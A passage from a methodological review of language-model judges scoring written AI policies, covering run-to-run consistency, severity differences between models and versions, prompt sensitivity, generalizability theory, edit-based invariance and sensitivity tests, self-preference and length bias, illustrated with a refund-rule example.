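*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran each of three openly available models three times with identical settings and measured each model's agreement with itself by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Alpha was between 0.33 and 0.79 when the models judged whether summaries matched their source articles, and between 0.27 and 0.56 when they chose the better of two conversations. Even the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Self-agreement was also very low for the fluency of summaries, the quality in the study that most resembles clarity. The choice of statistic may explain part of this, because alpha falls when nearly all the texts deserve similar marks.

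Some studies report much more stability, usually because they measure averages, but a company scoring one policy needs to know how much that policy's own score varies. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), Qwen3-32B's overall agreement rate on 3,771 records varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across three temperatures. The paper treats this as an upper bound on run-to-run variation, but it applies only to the average, because individual verdicts can change in opposite directions and cancel out. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini repeat its scoring ten times on 200 cases per task. The averages were steady enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but their margins of error were about as large as the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

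Repeating a request measures a model's consistency only if the model produces a new answer each time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected about 350,000 judgments of chatbot replies, but the service that relayed the requests at first returned a stored copy of an earlier answer for 99.8% of the repeats. Without a check of the response identifiers, the models would have looked perfectly consistent.

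### A different model or a new version

Models differ in severity, meaning how harshly they mark in general. On the Brazilian essays, which were marked on a scale of 1,000, Sunkavalli found that the most lenient of the twelve models averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest averaged 189 below it. All twelve had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference in marks does not affect a correlation, so a company that chose its scorer by correlation alone could not tell a lenient model from a harsh one.

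The choice of model matters a great deal when scores are compared with a pass mark. With a threshold of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed on the human reference mark but failed when Amazon's Nova Lite scored them. The reference marks came from practice websites and contain errors, but the gap between the harshest and most lenient models doesn't depend on them.

Severity also changed with every version step that Sunkavalli examined. Scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, rose by 125 from Nova Lite to its successor, and fell by 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. The models ran on a hosted platform, so changes in the serving software may have contributed. One model became unavailable during the study. A company that tracks the clarity of its policies over time could therefore see scores fall only because the scoring model was upgraded, and be unable to rescore the old texts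 with the old model.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether newer models judge better. They used four sizes of Qwen3 (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and four successive MiniMax releases (M2 to M2.7). The models judged four datasets. Three consisted of pairs of answers, with 419, 894 and 1,997 usable pairs, and the fourth had 200 technical answers to rate on a three-level scale.

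The second-smallest Qwen3 model was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs (0.617 against 0.463), and on a sample from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbot replies. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only these two remained significant after correction for multiple testing. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases was significant, even before the correction. On the PandaLM pairs, the largest Qwen3 model was no more accurate than the smallest (0.769 against 0.779).

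These results are compatible with Sunkavalli's large version effects because the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues compared how many choices each model got right. If one release is wrong on ten pairs and the next on ten others, accuracy stays the same although twenty verdicts have changed. A choice between two answers also doesn't reveal a change in severity, because a harsher model can lower both scores equally. An upgrade can therefore change a policy's score without changing the model's accuracy.

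### A different prompt

Kim and colleagues reversed only the numbers in a rubric, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and converted the reversed scores back before comparing. GPT-4o mini gave a summary the same score 90.1% of the time when asked again with the same rubric, but only 65.2% of the time with the reversed one. In 30 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, agreement with the original scores was more than two percentage points lower with the reversed rubric than when the original rubric was repeated.

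A repeat test can make the wrong model look better here, because Gemma-4-31B repeated its own scores more often than GPT-5.4, but its scores depended much more on how the scale was numbered. On the same summaries, the repeat rates were 97.7% for Gemma and 86.2% for GPT-5.4. After the numbering was reversed, the two models were almost level, at 80.8% for Gemma and 81.9% for GPT-5.4.

Other details of the prompt's layout can also affect scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six models on four datasets and found that the position of a score option in the list affects how often a model picks it. This effect changed rankings even where the average correlation with human scores barely changed. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that listing the scores from high to low, or labelling them with letters, made some models score more consistently. The order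 of the dimensions could also affect scores, unless the scorer rates each one in a separate call.

Rewording a rubric can also change which models score more harshly. The models in Sunkavalli's study kept almost the same order of severity with a paraphrased Portuguese rubric (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order), but the correlation was only 0.56 with a paraphrased English one.

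Reference material in the prompt can affect scores more than temperature does. In the physics study, DeepSeek-V3.2's average marking error, as a fraction of the available marks, was about 0.19 without a worked solution, 0.11 with a correct one and 0.36 with a false one. Changing the temperature moved these figures by about 0.01 at most. A company that puts a poor "model policy" into its scoring prompt similarly risks less accurate scores.

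Some evidence suggests that prompts matter less. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three prompting strategies and argues that they caused little variation relative to other sources, even when their interaction with the choice of model is included. *AgentJudgeBench* found a difference of more than five percentage points between prompt formats for one combination of judge and judged model, but the size of the difference varied between combinations, and on hard queries so did its direction. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its own scorer will respond to changes in wording as another scorer does.

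### Adding up the sources of variation

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others set out in full in 1972, estimates these effects in one calculation. An investigator has several models score the same documents several times, then divides the variance of the scores among its sources. The figures below are invented and describe scores for clarity on a five-point scale.

| Source | Variance | What it means |
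|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.40 | Some policies score higher than others across all models |
| Models | 0.15 | Some models are harsher on every policy |
| Document by model | 0.20 | Particular models score particular policies unusually high or low |
| Residual | 0.10 | The same model gives the same policy a different score on another run |

Reliability is then the share of variance that comes from the documents:

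reliability = document variance / (document variance + error variance)

Harshness cancels out of a ranking in which the same models score every policy, so the 0.15 counts as error only when an organisation compares scores with a fixed threshold. With m models and r runs of each:

ranking error = 0.20/m + 0.10/(m × r)

absolute error = 0.15/m + 0.20/m + 0.10/(m × r)

| Design | Ranking documents | Absolute scores |
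|---|---|---|
| One model, one run | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.57 | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.47 |
| One model, ten runs | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.01) = 0.66 | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.01) = 0.53 |
| Three models, one run each | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.067 + 0.033) = 0.80 | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.067 + 0.033) = 0.73 |

Calling three models once each gives a more reliable score than calling one model ten times, because extra runs reduce only the residual. Even with unlimited runs, one model's reliability for ranking could not exceed 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Anand derives the same kind of ceiling for chatbot benchmarks, where adding test questions cannot remove a judge's bias toward a particular chatbot.

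Anand also uses error variance to calculate the smallest gap between two scores that chance is unlikely to explain, 1.96 × √(2 × ranking error). In the invented example, this gap is 1.5 points for one model run once and 0.9 points for three models. A 0.2-point gap between two policies is far below both.

Rerunning one model hides most of this, because the model's peculiar reactions to particular policies recur in every run and look like real differences between documents. In the example, the reliability across repeats would be (0.40 + 0.20) / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10), or 0.86, for a single run and 0.98 for the average of ten runs. For ranking across models, the reliability of that ten-run average is only 0.66. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) reports only reliability across repeats. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 technical solutions five times each, with a reliability of 0.75 for a single run and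 0.94 for the five-run average, but another model might have ranked the same solutions differently.

Sunkavalli's measured variances are similar in pattern to the invented ones. Essays and their topics accounted for 60.2% of the variance, differences in severity between models for 16.7%, interactions between models and particular essays or topics for 15.3%, and repeated runs for 7.8%. With the same formulas, the reliability for ranking is 0.72 for one model run once, 0.79 for one model run ten times, and 0.89 for three models run once each. For absolute scores, it is 0.60, 0.65 and 0.82.

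All such figures depend on which models and documents the investigator includes. The ceiling for a single judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, was 0.60 when Anand included nine judges, among them an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with six current models. If a company's policies all came from one legal team and their variance was only 0.10, one run of one model would rank them with a reliability of 0.25, even though its errors would be no larger than before.

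*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats any reliability under 0.7 as evidence that a model is unfit to judge. Zhu argues against using a fixed cut-off. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% produced internal-consistency coefficients from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the texts differed in quality.

Zhu argues more broadly that data from one model with one prompt contain no separate variance for the scorer, so any statistic computed from them mixes the scorer's errors with properties of the texts and the checklist. Two other statistics, both used with a pass mark, can be misread in the same way. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether a pass would agree with the result on a much longer checklist. With a pass mark of five points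 out of ten, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the correct decision on 92.8% of the science answers it scored. The dependability index was 0.60 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81, close to the 0.54 and 0.78 that error-free marks would have produced.

To measure the effect of wording, Zhu proposes scoring the same texts with several paraphrases of the instruction. This works even for a model that always gives a text the same score when the same instruction is repeated. In one simulation of such a model, repeating the instruction would have given a reliability of 1.00, while paraphrasing it gave an average of 0.87. But three paraphrases are too few for a precise estimate, since the middle 90% of estimates across simulated studies ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

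An organisation that only wants a ranking could ask a model which of two policies is clearer, instead of asking it for a mark. When Anand had four judges compare chatbots with a fixed baseline, the single-judge ceiling was 0.99, higher than for any marking scheme tested. However, the test covered only about a dozen chatbots. The order of the answers also mattered, as a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Yang and colleagues found that reversing the order changed 14.7% of the verdicts from the newest MiniMax model they tested. The organisation would therefore need to run each comparison in both orders, and the result still wouldn't show whether the better policy is good enough to approve.

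### Errors that models share

The gain from adding models depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose k scores each have an error with variance s², and any two errors correlate at r. The variance of their sum has k terms of s² and k(k − 1) terms of r × s². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the mean error = s² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If r is 0, averaging three scores reduces the error variance to a third. As k grows, the error variance approaches r × s², so averaging more scores does not remove the shared error.

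Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of repeated votes by having one model vote several times on the LLMBar pairs at temperature 0.7. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax. Compared with one vote, five votes reduce the error variance by only 4% when the correlation is 0.95, and by 24% when it is 0.70. So accuracy rose very little for the smallest Qwen3 model, from 0.463 with one vote to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

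Using judges from different developers may help somewhat. In a test with five openly available models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how they used the scale. But mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed, and disagreement does not prove that the judges' errors are independent.

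Generalizability theory cannot detect an error that all the models share, because it counts that error as a difference between documents. Suppose that, in the invented example, 0.15 of the 0.40 document variance comes from the models' shared preference for polish, which is unrelated to clarity, and the other 0.25 comes from clarity. The three-model ranking still has a reliability of 0.80, but clarity accounts for only half (0.25 / 0.50) of the variance in the average scores. With an unlimited number of models, reliability would reach 1.00, but clarity's share would rise only to 63% (0.25 / 0.40).

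### Stable and wrong

Anand compared the reliability of scores with their agreement with experts on a benchmark of news summaries. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and fifty articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the consensus of three experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the last four increases in design size did not raise it further. Sunkavalli found a similar gap on essays. Nine of the twelve models reached the conventional standard of 0.80 for self-consistency with a single run. But on three of four sets of English essays, two trained raters' marks were closer to each other than even the best model's marks were to a trained rater's.

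Five models might each give the refund rule 4 out of 5 for clarity in all ten runs, and all fifty scores could still reflect the rule's style rather than its clarity. Another fifty runs on the same sentence would not show whether they do. A better test would be to replace "safety problem" with a definite list of hazards, keep the style the same, and see whether the score rises.

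## Does the score follow changes in meaning or only changes in wording?

Editing a policy and scoring it again shows what the scorer responds to. Defining "safety problem" in the refund rule should raise the rule's clarity score, but reordering its three duties should not change the score. A scorer that responds mainly to style could get both cases wrong.

### Two conditions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this idea into a formal test for language-model judges. They classify edits by their effect on the correct verdict rather than by size, since changing two words may reverse the verdict while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it unchanged. The classification depends on the quality being judged. More formal wording should affect a judgment of tone but not a judgment of whether a claim fits its evidence.

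They then compute two proportions:

S = share of meaning-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity. A program that gives every policy 4 out of 5 has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its score after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. S and R average 0.5 in both cases, although neither program measures quality, so Chen and colleagues report the pair (S, R) rather than combining them into one number.

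S and R come from separate sets of edits, so neither limits the other. A judge whose scores never change with formatting might change its scores for every change of meaning or for none. A high R also means little without a high S, because a judge that picked scores at random would change its score after most edits of any kind.

Many scorers give grades, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. A company that ignores small differences will get a higher S and a lower R than one that counts every tenth of a point. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade, turned the grades into verdicts with a cut-off they controlled, and compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90.

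### What judges noticed in scientific claims

The quality they tested was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One language model edited well-supported sentences, making a single kind of change in each, and a model from a different family checked that the facts and the register stayed the same. Some edits widened a claim's scope (the range of situations it covers), for example by changing "some" to "all". Others raised its strength (how firmly it is stated), for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the formatting, the order of clauses or the register.

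Three people then read the pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. Any two of them gave the same answer about 85% of the time. The results include only edits whose intended effect was confirmed by a majority, which left 246 meaning-changing edits and 96 controls.

People made this decision because a model had made it badly in an earlier version of the procedure. In that version, the checking model had to agree that an edit widened the claim. It rejected all 12 strength edits, each time with a note that there was a change but it didn't matter. Keeping that rule would have removed the edits that models tend to miss from the test, and the judges would have looked more sensitive than they were.

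The study tested seven judges from seven vendors across four domains. On average, their verdicts stayed the same after nearly all the harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed after only about a third of the edits that should have changed them (R = 0.319).

| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
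| Restate one observation as a standing fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | Control | 8.4% |
| Make the register more formal | Control | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Control | 2.9% |

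The judges detected 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits, a difference of 12.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges detected scope edits more often, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues had predicted a difference of 33 points and said beforehand that anything below 10 would refute their prediction, so the result passed narrowly. Detection rates for the two groups also overlap, since the judges detected removed conditions, a type of strength edit, more often than two of the four types of scope edit. Chen and colleagues afterwards tried another way of grouping the edits, which fits the data slightly better.

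The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561. It was also the least repeatable, giving a sentence the same grade twice only 41% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite repeated its grades perfectly but had an R of 0.408. Choosing the most repeatable judge would therefore have meant rejecting the most sensitive one. Chen and colleagues expect that averaging repeated runs or several models would raise S without raising R, but have not yet tested this.

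None of the sentences came from a written AI policy, so applying these results to policies is an inference. The tasks differ in at least two ways. A judge of scientific claims can compare the sentence with its evidence, while a policy scorer usually has only the policy. The strength edits also made claims stronger, whereas replacing "must" with "should" makes a rule weaker. In both cases, though, changing a word or two alters the strength of the sentence but leaves it fluent, which gives some reason to expect that policy scorers will fail to detect such changes. Most of the seven judges are small, cheap models, and larger ones may detect more of these changes.

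Researchers at RAND had already published similar work when Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured judges' sensitivity. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rewrites texts to reverse the correct verdict, and also paraphrases and reformats them. In one test, a model edited records of AI agents at work, and people reviewed the edits. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of 16 records correctly when the edits made the agent comply with the rubric, but only 11 of 16 when they introduced a violation. GPT-4o judged 15 and 14 correctly. The figures are rough, with only 16 records in each group, but they show again that a judge can miss a small change for the worse.

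The same research suggests that graded scores are less stable under rewording than yes-or-no verdicts. On a scale from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only four of ten paraphrased student essays. The paraphrasing may not have caused all of the misses, because the judge might have disagreed with the expected scores for the original essays too. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether judges could find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. Paraphrasing the reasoning at that step in 285 records barely affected accuracy, which went from 61.1% to 62.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 58.6% to 58.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Scoring a policy from 1 to 5 is more like scoring the essays than finding the faulty step.

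### Editing the refund rule

The same test works on a policy if someone writes down beforehand which dimensions each edit should move. With clarity, completeness and actionability defined as before, the predictions for the refund rule could look like this:

| Edit | Clarity | Completeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice: "A supervisor's approval must be obtained by the support assistant" | Same | Same | Same |
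| The three duties in a different order | Same | Same | Same |
| "Must" becomes "should" | Down | Same or down | Same |
| "Any refund above $200" becomes "large refunds" | Down | Down | Down |
| "A supervisor's approval" becomes "approval" | Same | Down | Down |
| "$200" becomes "$2,000" | Same | Same | Same |
| A new sentence covers shifts without a supervisor | Same | Up | Same |

If the rule says "should", readers may disagree about whether the assistant can skip approval when a customer is in a hurry. If it says "large refunds", the assistant has no figure to check, so the rule no longer makes clear whether a $250 refund needs approval. Deleting the mention of the supervisor leaves it clear which refunds need approval but not who can give it. Reviewers might dispute some of these predictions, particularly for the completeness of the "should" version, and they need to settle those disputes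 before they see any scores.

Raising the limit to $2,000 greatly changes what the policy requires, but an accurate scorer would not change any of the three marks, because the new limit is as clear and easy to apply as the old one. A company calculating R for clarity should therefore count only the edits that ought to change the clarity mark. To assess whether the limit is sensible, it would need a separate dimension.

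Edits meant to preserve meaning need checking too. The passive version in the table keeps "by the support assistant", but a shorter passive, "approval must be obtained", would omit who has to get the approval. Chen and colleagues had similar trouble with edits meant only to lengthen a sentence. Their editing model added phrases such as "as is well known", which introduced claims that were not in the evidence. After they filtered those phrases out, one annotator still thought that describing a thing more precisely changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. They dropped both kinds of lengthening edit from the results, so their value of S does not cover added length. Rewording a behaviour policy may also change how often a model complies, even if every obligation stays the same.

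Chen and colleagues' R counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. If the clarity score rises when "above $200" becomes "large refunds", the scorer has responded to the edit, but the score should have fallen because the new wording is vaguer. A company should therefore compare each change in score with the table's prediction. It should also score the unedited rule several times to see how much scores vary by chance.

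Crossing the two kinds of edit gives a direct test of whether a clarity score measures clarity or polish. The company writes four versions of the rule, plain or polished and with an exact limit or a vague one, and averages several runs of the scorer on each. With invented scores, the result might be:

| | "Above $200" | "Large refunds" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Polished wording | 4.2 | 4.1 |

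In this example, polish adds 0.6 points and the exact limit adds 0.1. The polished rule with the vague limit therefore scores half a point higher than the plain rule with the exact limit, although the vague limit would be much harder for the assistant to apply. One rule is too little evidence for a general conclusion, but the same pattern across thirty policies would be strong evidence that the score mostly reflects style.

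### Where in the document the change sits

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, tested whether the location of a change affects how much weight a model gives it, which matters because a change to a forty-page policy may be on any page. They took Wikipedia passages of 1 to 19 sentences and altered one sentence in each by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name or date. Seven models then compared the original with the altered passage and rated how similar they were in meaning, from 0 to 100. This task is easier than quality scoring in one respect, because the model sees both versions, while a policy scorer usually sees one at a time.

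GPT-4o deducted up to 5.3 more points for a change in the first half of the passage than for one in the second half, and Gemma 4 deducted up to 6.0 more. For the other five models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, the difference was about one point or less when the surrounding text was the original. The effect also depended on the prompt. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of the scoring bands from Gemma's prompt, its difference for inserted negations fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. Companies therefore have reason to test their own scorer for this effect by placing the same altered rule at the beginning, middle and end of a policy.

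Changing a sentence affected every model's ratings less in longer passages. When one sentence was negated in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 99% of the pairs at 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. A high rating is reasonable here because nearly all the sentences are the same. In a policy, though, the altered sentence may be the rule about when the assistant must hand over to a person, and a single score for the whole document could hardly reflect that change. Scoring each rule separately would make it easier to see.

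All seven models penalised inserted negations most, replaced names less, and swaps between "and" and "or" least. Aksoy and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models understood the negated sentences or just treat any added "not" as a major change. The lighter penalty for "and"/"or" swaps is a concern for policies because, if "or" replaces "and" before the last duty in the refund rule, the assistant can comply by logging a refund without asking for approval.

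The surrounding text also affected the ratings. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and edit, the models rated the passages as more similar when the sentences around the change came from an unrelated article. This may be because related sentences can contradict the altered one, which makes the change easier to detect. If that also holds for policies, a scorer would be more likely to detect an error in a limit that several rules repeat than in one that appears only once.

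Aksoy and colleagues didn't test deletions, such as the loss of the word "supervisor". They cite *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't See What's Missing* (Fu and colleagues, 2025), which gave models a document and a copy with content removed. A policy scorer has no original to compare with, so a deletion could be even harder to notice unless the rubric includes an item about the missing information, such as "Does the policy say who can approve a refund?"

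But breaking a text into small parts does not guarantee a more sensitive score. In one variant, Gemma turned each passage into short statements of subject, relation and object, and a program counted how many statements the two passages shared. Even pairs of identical passages averaged only 58 out of 100, because Gemma often extracted different statements from the same text. Edited pairs outscored identical pairs of the same length about 40% of the time. Items with fixed wording avoid this problem, though their answers can still vary between runs.

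### When the same model writes and scores

Many drafting teams will ask a model to polish a policy and then ask the same model to score it, but the polishing may change the rules. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example in which a model added new information when told only to polish a reviewer's comments on a scientific paper. A team that polishes the refund rule should therefore check that the new version keeps every obligation and adds none before it attributes a higher score to better wording.

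Self-preference, a separate problem, is a model's tendency to rate its own text higher than the text deserves. The size and direction of the effect seem to vary by model. In *UDA* (2025), models judged answers to the same chatbot questions, and their ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below the other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because a model's own answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this method can still mislead, because a judge often picks its own wrong answer on questions it finds difficult, where it may be guessing.

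One test separated guessing from self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how likely the judge was to choose it. About half of the earlier findings of self-preference were then no longer statistically significant. Others became smaller but remained significant. On a set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-32B had favoured its own inferior answers 22.3% of the time, and about 12 percentage points of that remained. The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B had done so 41.4% of the time, and none of that remained. The models tested are mostly from 2024 or earlier.

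In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a comparison that removed differences in prose style. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients, such as a character or a setting, from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated all the selections on seven-point scales without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average marks, but mostly because some models made better selections, which the other judges also rated highly. After adjusting for selection quality and the judges' severity, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the researchers found an average difference of only 0.003 points.

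Judges scored the same selections about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to another language model, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this pattern. A model that drafts and scores a policy in the same conversation has a similar cue, so scoring in a new conversation that doesn't mention the author is a sensible precaution.

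Chae and colleagues' finding that self-preference disappears without labels is less reassuring for policies. Removing prose made their experiment cleaner, but it also removed the phrasing and rhythm that a model might favour in a policy it has just polished. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a small effect where prose was present. Gemma and LLaMA judges preferred feedback written by smaller models of their own family 3.8% and 2.6% more than the other judges did.

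A team can measure the effect on its own policies with two models, A and B. Each model polishes the same rule, people confirm that both versions keep every obligation, and each model scores both versions in a fresh conversation. Suppose A gives its own version 4.4 and B's version 4.0, while B gives both versions 4.1. If self-preference is equally strong in both models, then

self-preference = ((A's score for A − A's score for B) − (B's score for A − B's score for B)) / 2

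which is (0.4 − 0) / 2, or 0.2 points. A difference in quality that both models recognise cancels out, and so does a difference in overall severity. The calculation would not reveal a preference that both models share for machine-polished prose in general. To look for that, the team would have to add a version polished by a person and ask readers whether it is really any less clear.

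## Do longer policies score higher, and is that an error?

A longer policy often deserves a higher score for completeness, because settling more cases takes more words. A correlation between word count and score therefore doesn't show that a scorer is biased. Paired edits could separate the effect of coverage from the effect of length, but people may disagree about whether an edit that adds length is neutral, as Chen and colleagues' annotators did.

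Programs that score writing had this problem before language models existed. In the 1960s, Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade, one of the first programs to mark student essays, predicted human markers' grades from features a computer could count, including essay length. Good essays tend to be longer, so the method predicted grades fairly well, but a pupil who knew how it worked could have raised their mark by writing more.

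### A rubric that asks for a paragraph

Some rubrics count length as part of the quality being scored. AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is a collection of AI laws, bills, executive orders and standards kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). MIT researchers used a language model to score how well more than 1,000 of its documents cover various topics. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores of 684 federal documents. Many of these are written AI policies, so this is one of the few direct examples of a language model scoring such policies.

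Each document gets a score from 1 to 3 for each of 24 AI risks and 14 economic sectors. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the topic. For a risk, a 2 means a mention of no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures. A 3 ("good coverage") means comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. For a sector, a 3 typically takes several dedicated sentences.

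The word "typically" allows for concise drafting, but the rubric doesn't make clear which score a short, specific rule should get. The refund rule, for example, sets out three concrete duties in one sentence, which is too specific for a 2 and too short for a typical 3. A scorer that decides such cases by length will give wordier policies higher scores.

Hung and colleagues caution that high coverage reflects only the volume and extent of formal policy discussion and does not guarantee effective governance. Length is relevant to what coverage measures, but a reader who takes "good coverage" to mean a good policy will be misled.

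The length threshold also affects the study's combined measure. For each pairing of a risk with a sector, Hung and colleagues calculate

coverage = √(share × (0.1 + 0.9 × depth))

where share is the proportion of documents on the risk that also mention the sector, and depth is the proportion of documents mentioning both that reach good coverage. If share is 0.40 and depth is 0.25, coverage is 0.36. Suppose the drafters of some documents spread their existing duties over more sentences, and this lifts depth to 0.50. Coverage then rises to 0.47, although nobody has any new obligation.

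Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the scores. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents may be enough to reject a poor model, but they can hardly show whether length affects the chosen model's scores as it affects the reviewers' scores. Testing that would require a set of documents that included short, specific rules and long, vague ones.

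The model also had trouble with at least one topic, "governance failure." MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model's understanding of this topic was too poor to support the finding that it was among the most covered risks. AI governance documents contain a lot of text about committees and reporting lines, and the model may have counted some of it as coverage of how governance fails. Under the rubric that Hung and colleagues print, the scorer should not count such text as coverage of governance failure.

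### Why the studies disagree

Studies of other documents have conflicting results on length, largely because they varied it in different ways. In *MMReview*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models review scientific papers from a set of 240. The models' average scores rose with paper length, whether they read plain text or images of the pages. Human reviewers' scores did not follow this trend in several ranges of length.

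The comparison with human reviewers makes this stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because if longer papers were better, the reviewers should have scored them higher too. But it doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, longer papers may have longer appendices, which a busy reviewer can skip and a model reads in full. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score papers more accurately. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for 504 conference papers were closer to the human reviewers' average than another human reviewer's scores were. But that comparison did not test the effect of length, and scores that agree closely on average can still be biased.

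*DEER* (Han, Kim et al., 2026) found almost no relation between length and score. Sixteen AI systems each wrote a research report for each of 50 tasks, and GPT-5.2 scored all 800. The correlation between length and average quality score was −0.02, and the rank correlation was 0.10, which is statistically significant but small. Within 36 of the 50 tasks, the correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2. If length and score were unrelated in every task, about 27 tasks would fall in that range by chance, given only 16 reports per task, so the results give no sign that length mattered for some tasks and not others.

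The scoring instructions may explain much of the difference. Gao and colleagues gave their models general guidelines for reviewers. Han and colleagues gave theirs narrow rubric items and, for each task, a list of the content that experts expected in the report. Under these instructions, a report that lacked this content could not get high marks, however much else it contained. Length still mattered somewhat, because one item requires an introduction of "adequate length". Testing this explanation would require scoring the same reports with and without the experts' lists.

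The correlation between length and score, whether positive or near zero, doesn't prove whether a scorer is biased toward length. If the longer reports were slightly worse on average, a scorer that rewarded length could still have given them the same scores as the short ones.

The largest study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), tested 21 models as judges on 2,391 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, which human experts had also judged. It defined verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the model's verdict. This correlation was below 0.011 for every model, whereas work from 2023 had attributed 20–40% of the variance to verbosity. Chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02 with this many pairs, so the study detected no relation between length and verdict.

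Chen and colleagues contrast this result with one from another dataset, where a rule based only on length matched the labels better than a language-model judge did. They argue that both results can hold because the problem is in that dataset's labels, which were based on how each text was generated, and the method of generation also affected length. MT-Bench is harder to explain because its labels are human votes, yet a simple predictor that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of them. Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their account of predictable labels is incomplete or people largely prefer longer answers. If people do prefer longer answers, some of that preference should have appeared in the verdicts of Norman and colleagues' models, which agreed with 79% to 85% of the non-tied human votes. Perhaps the predictor relied mostly on features other than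 length, such as formatting.

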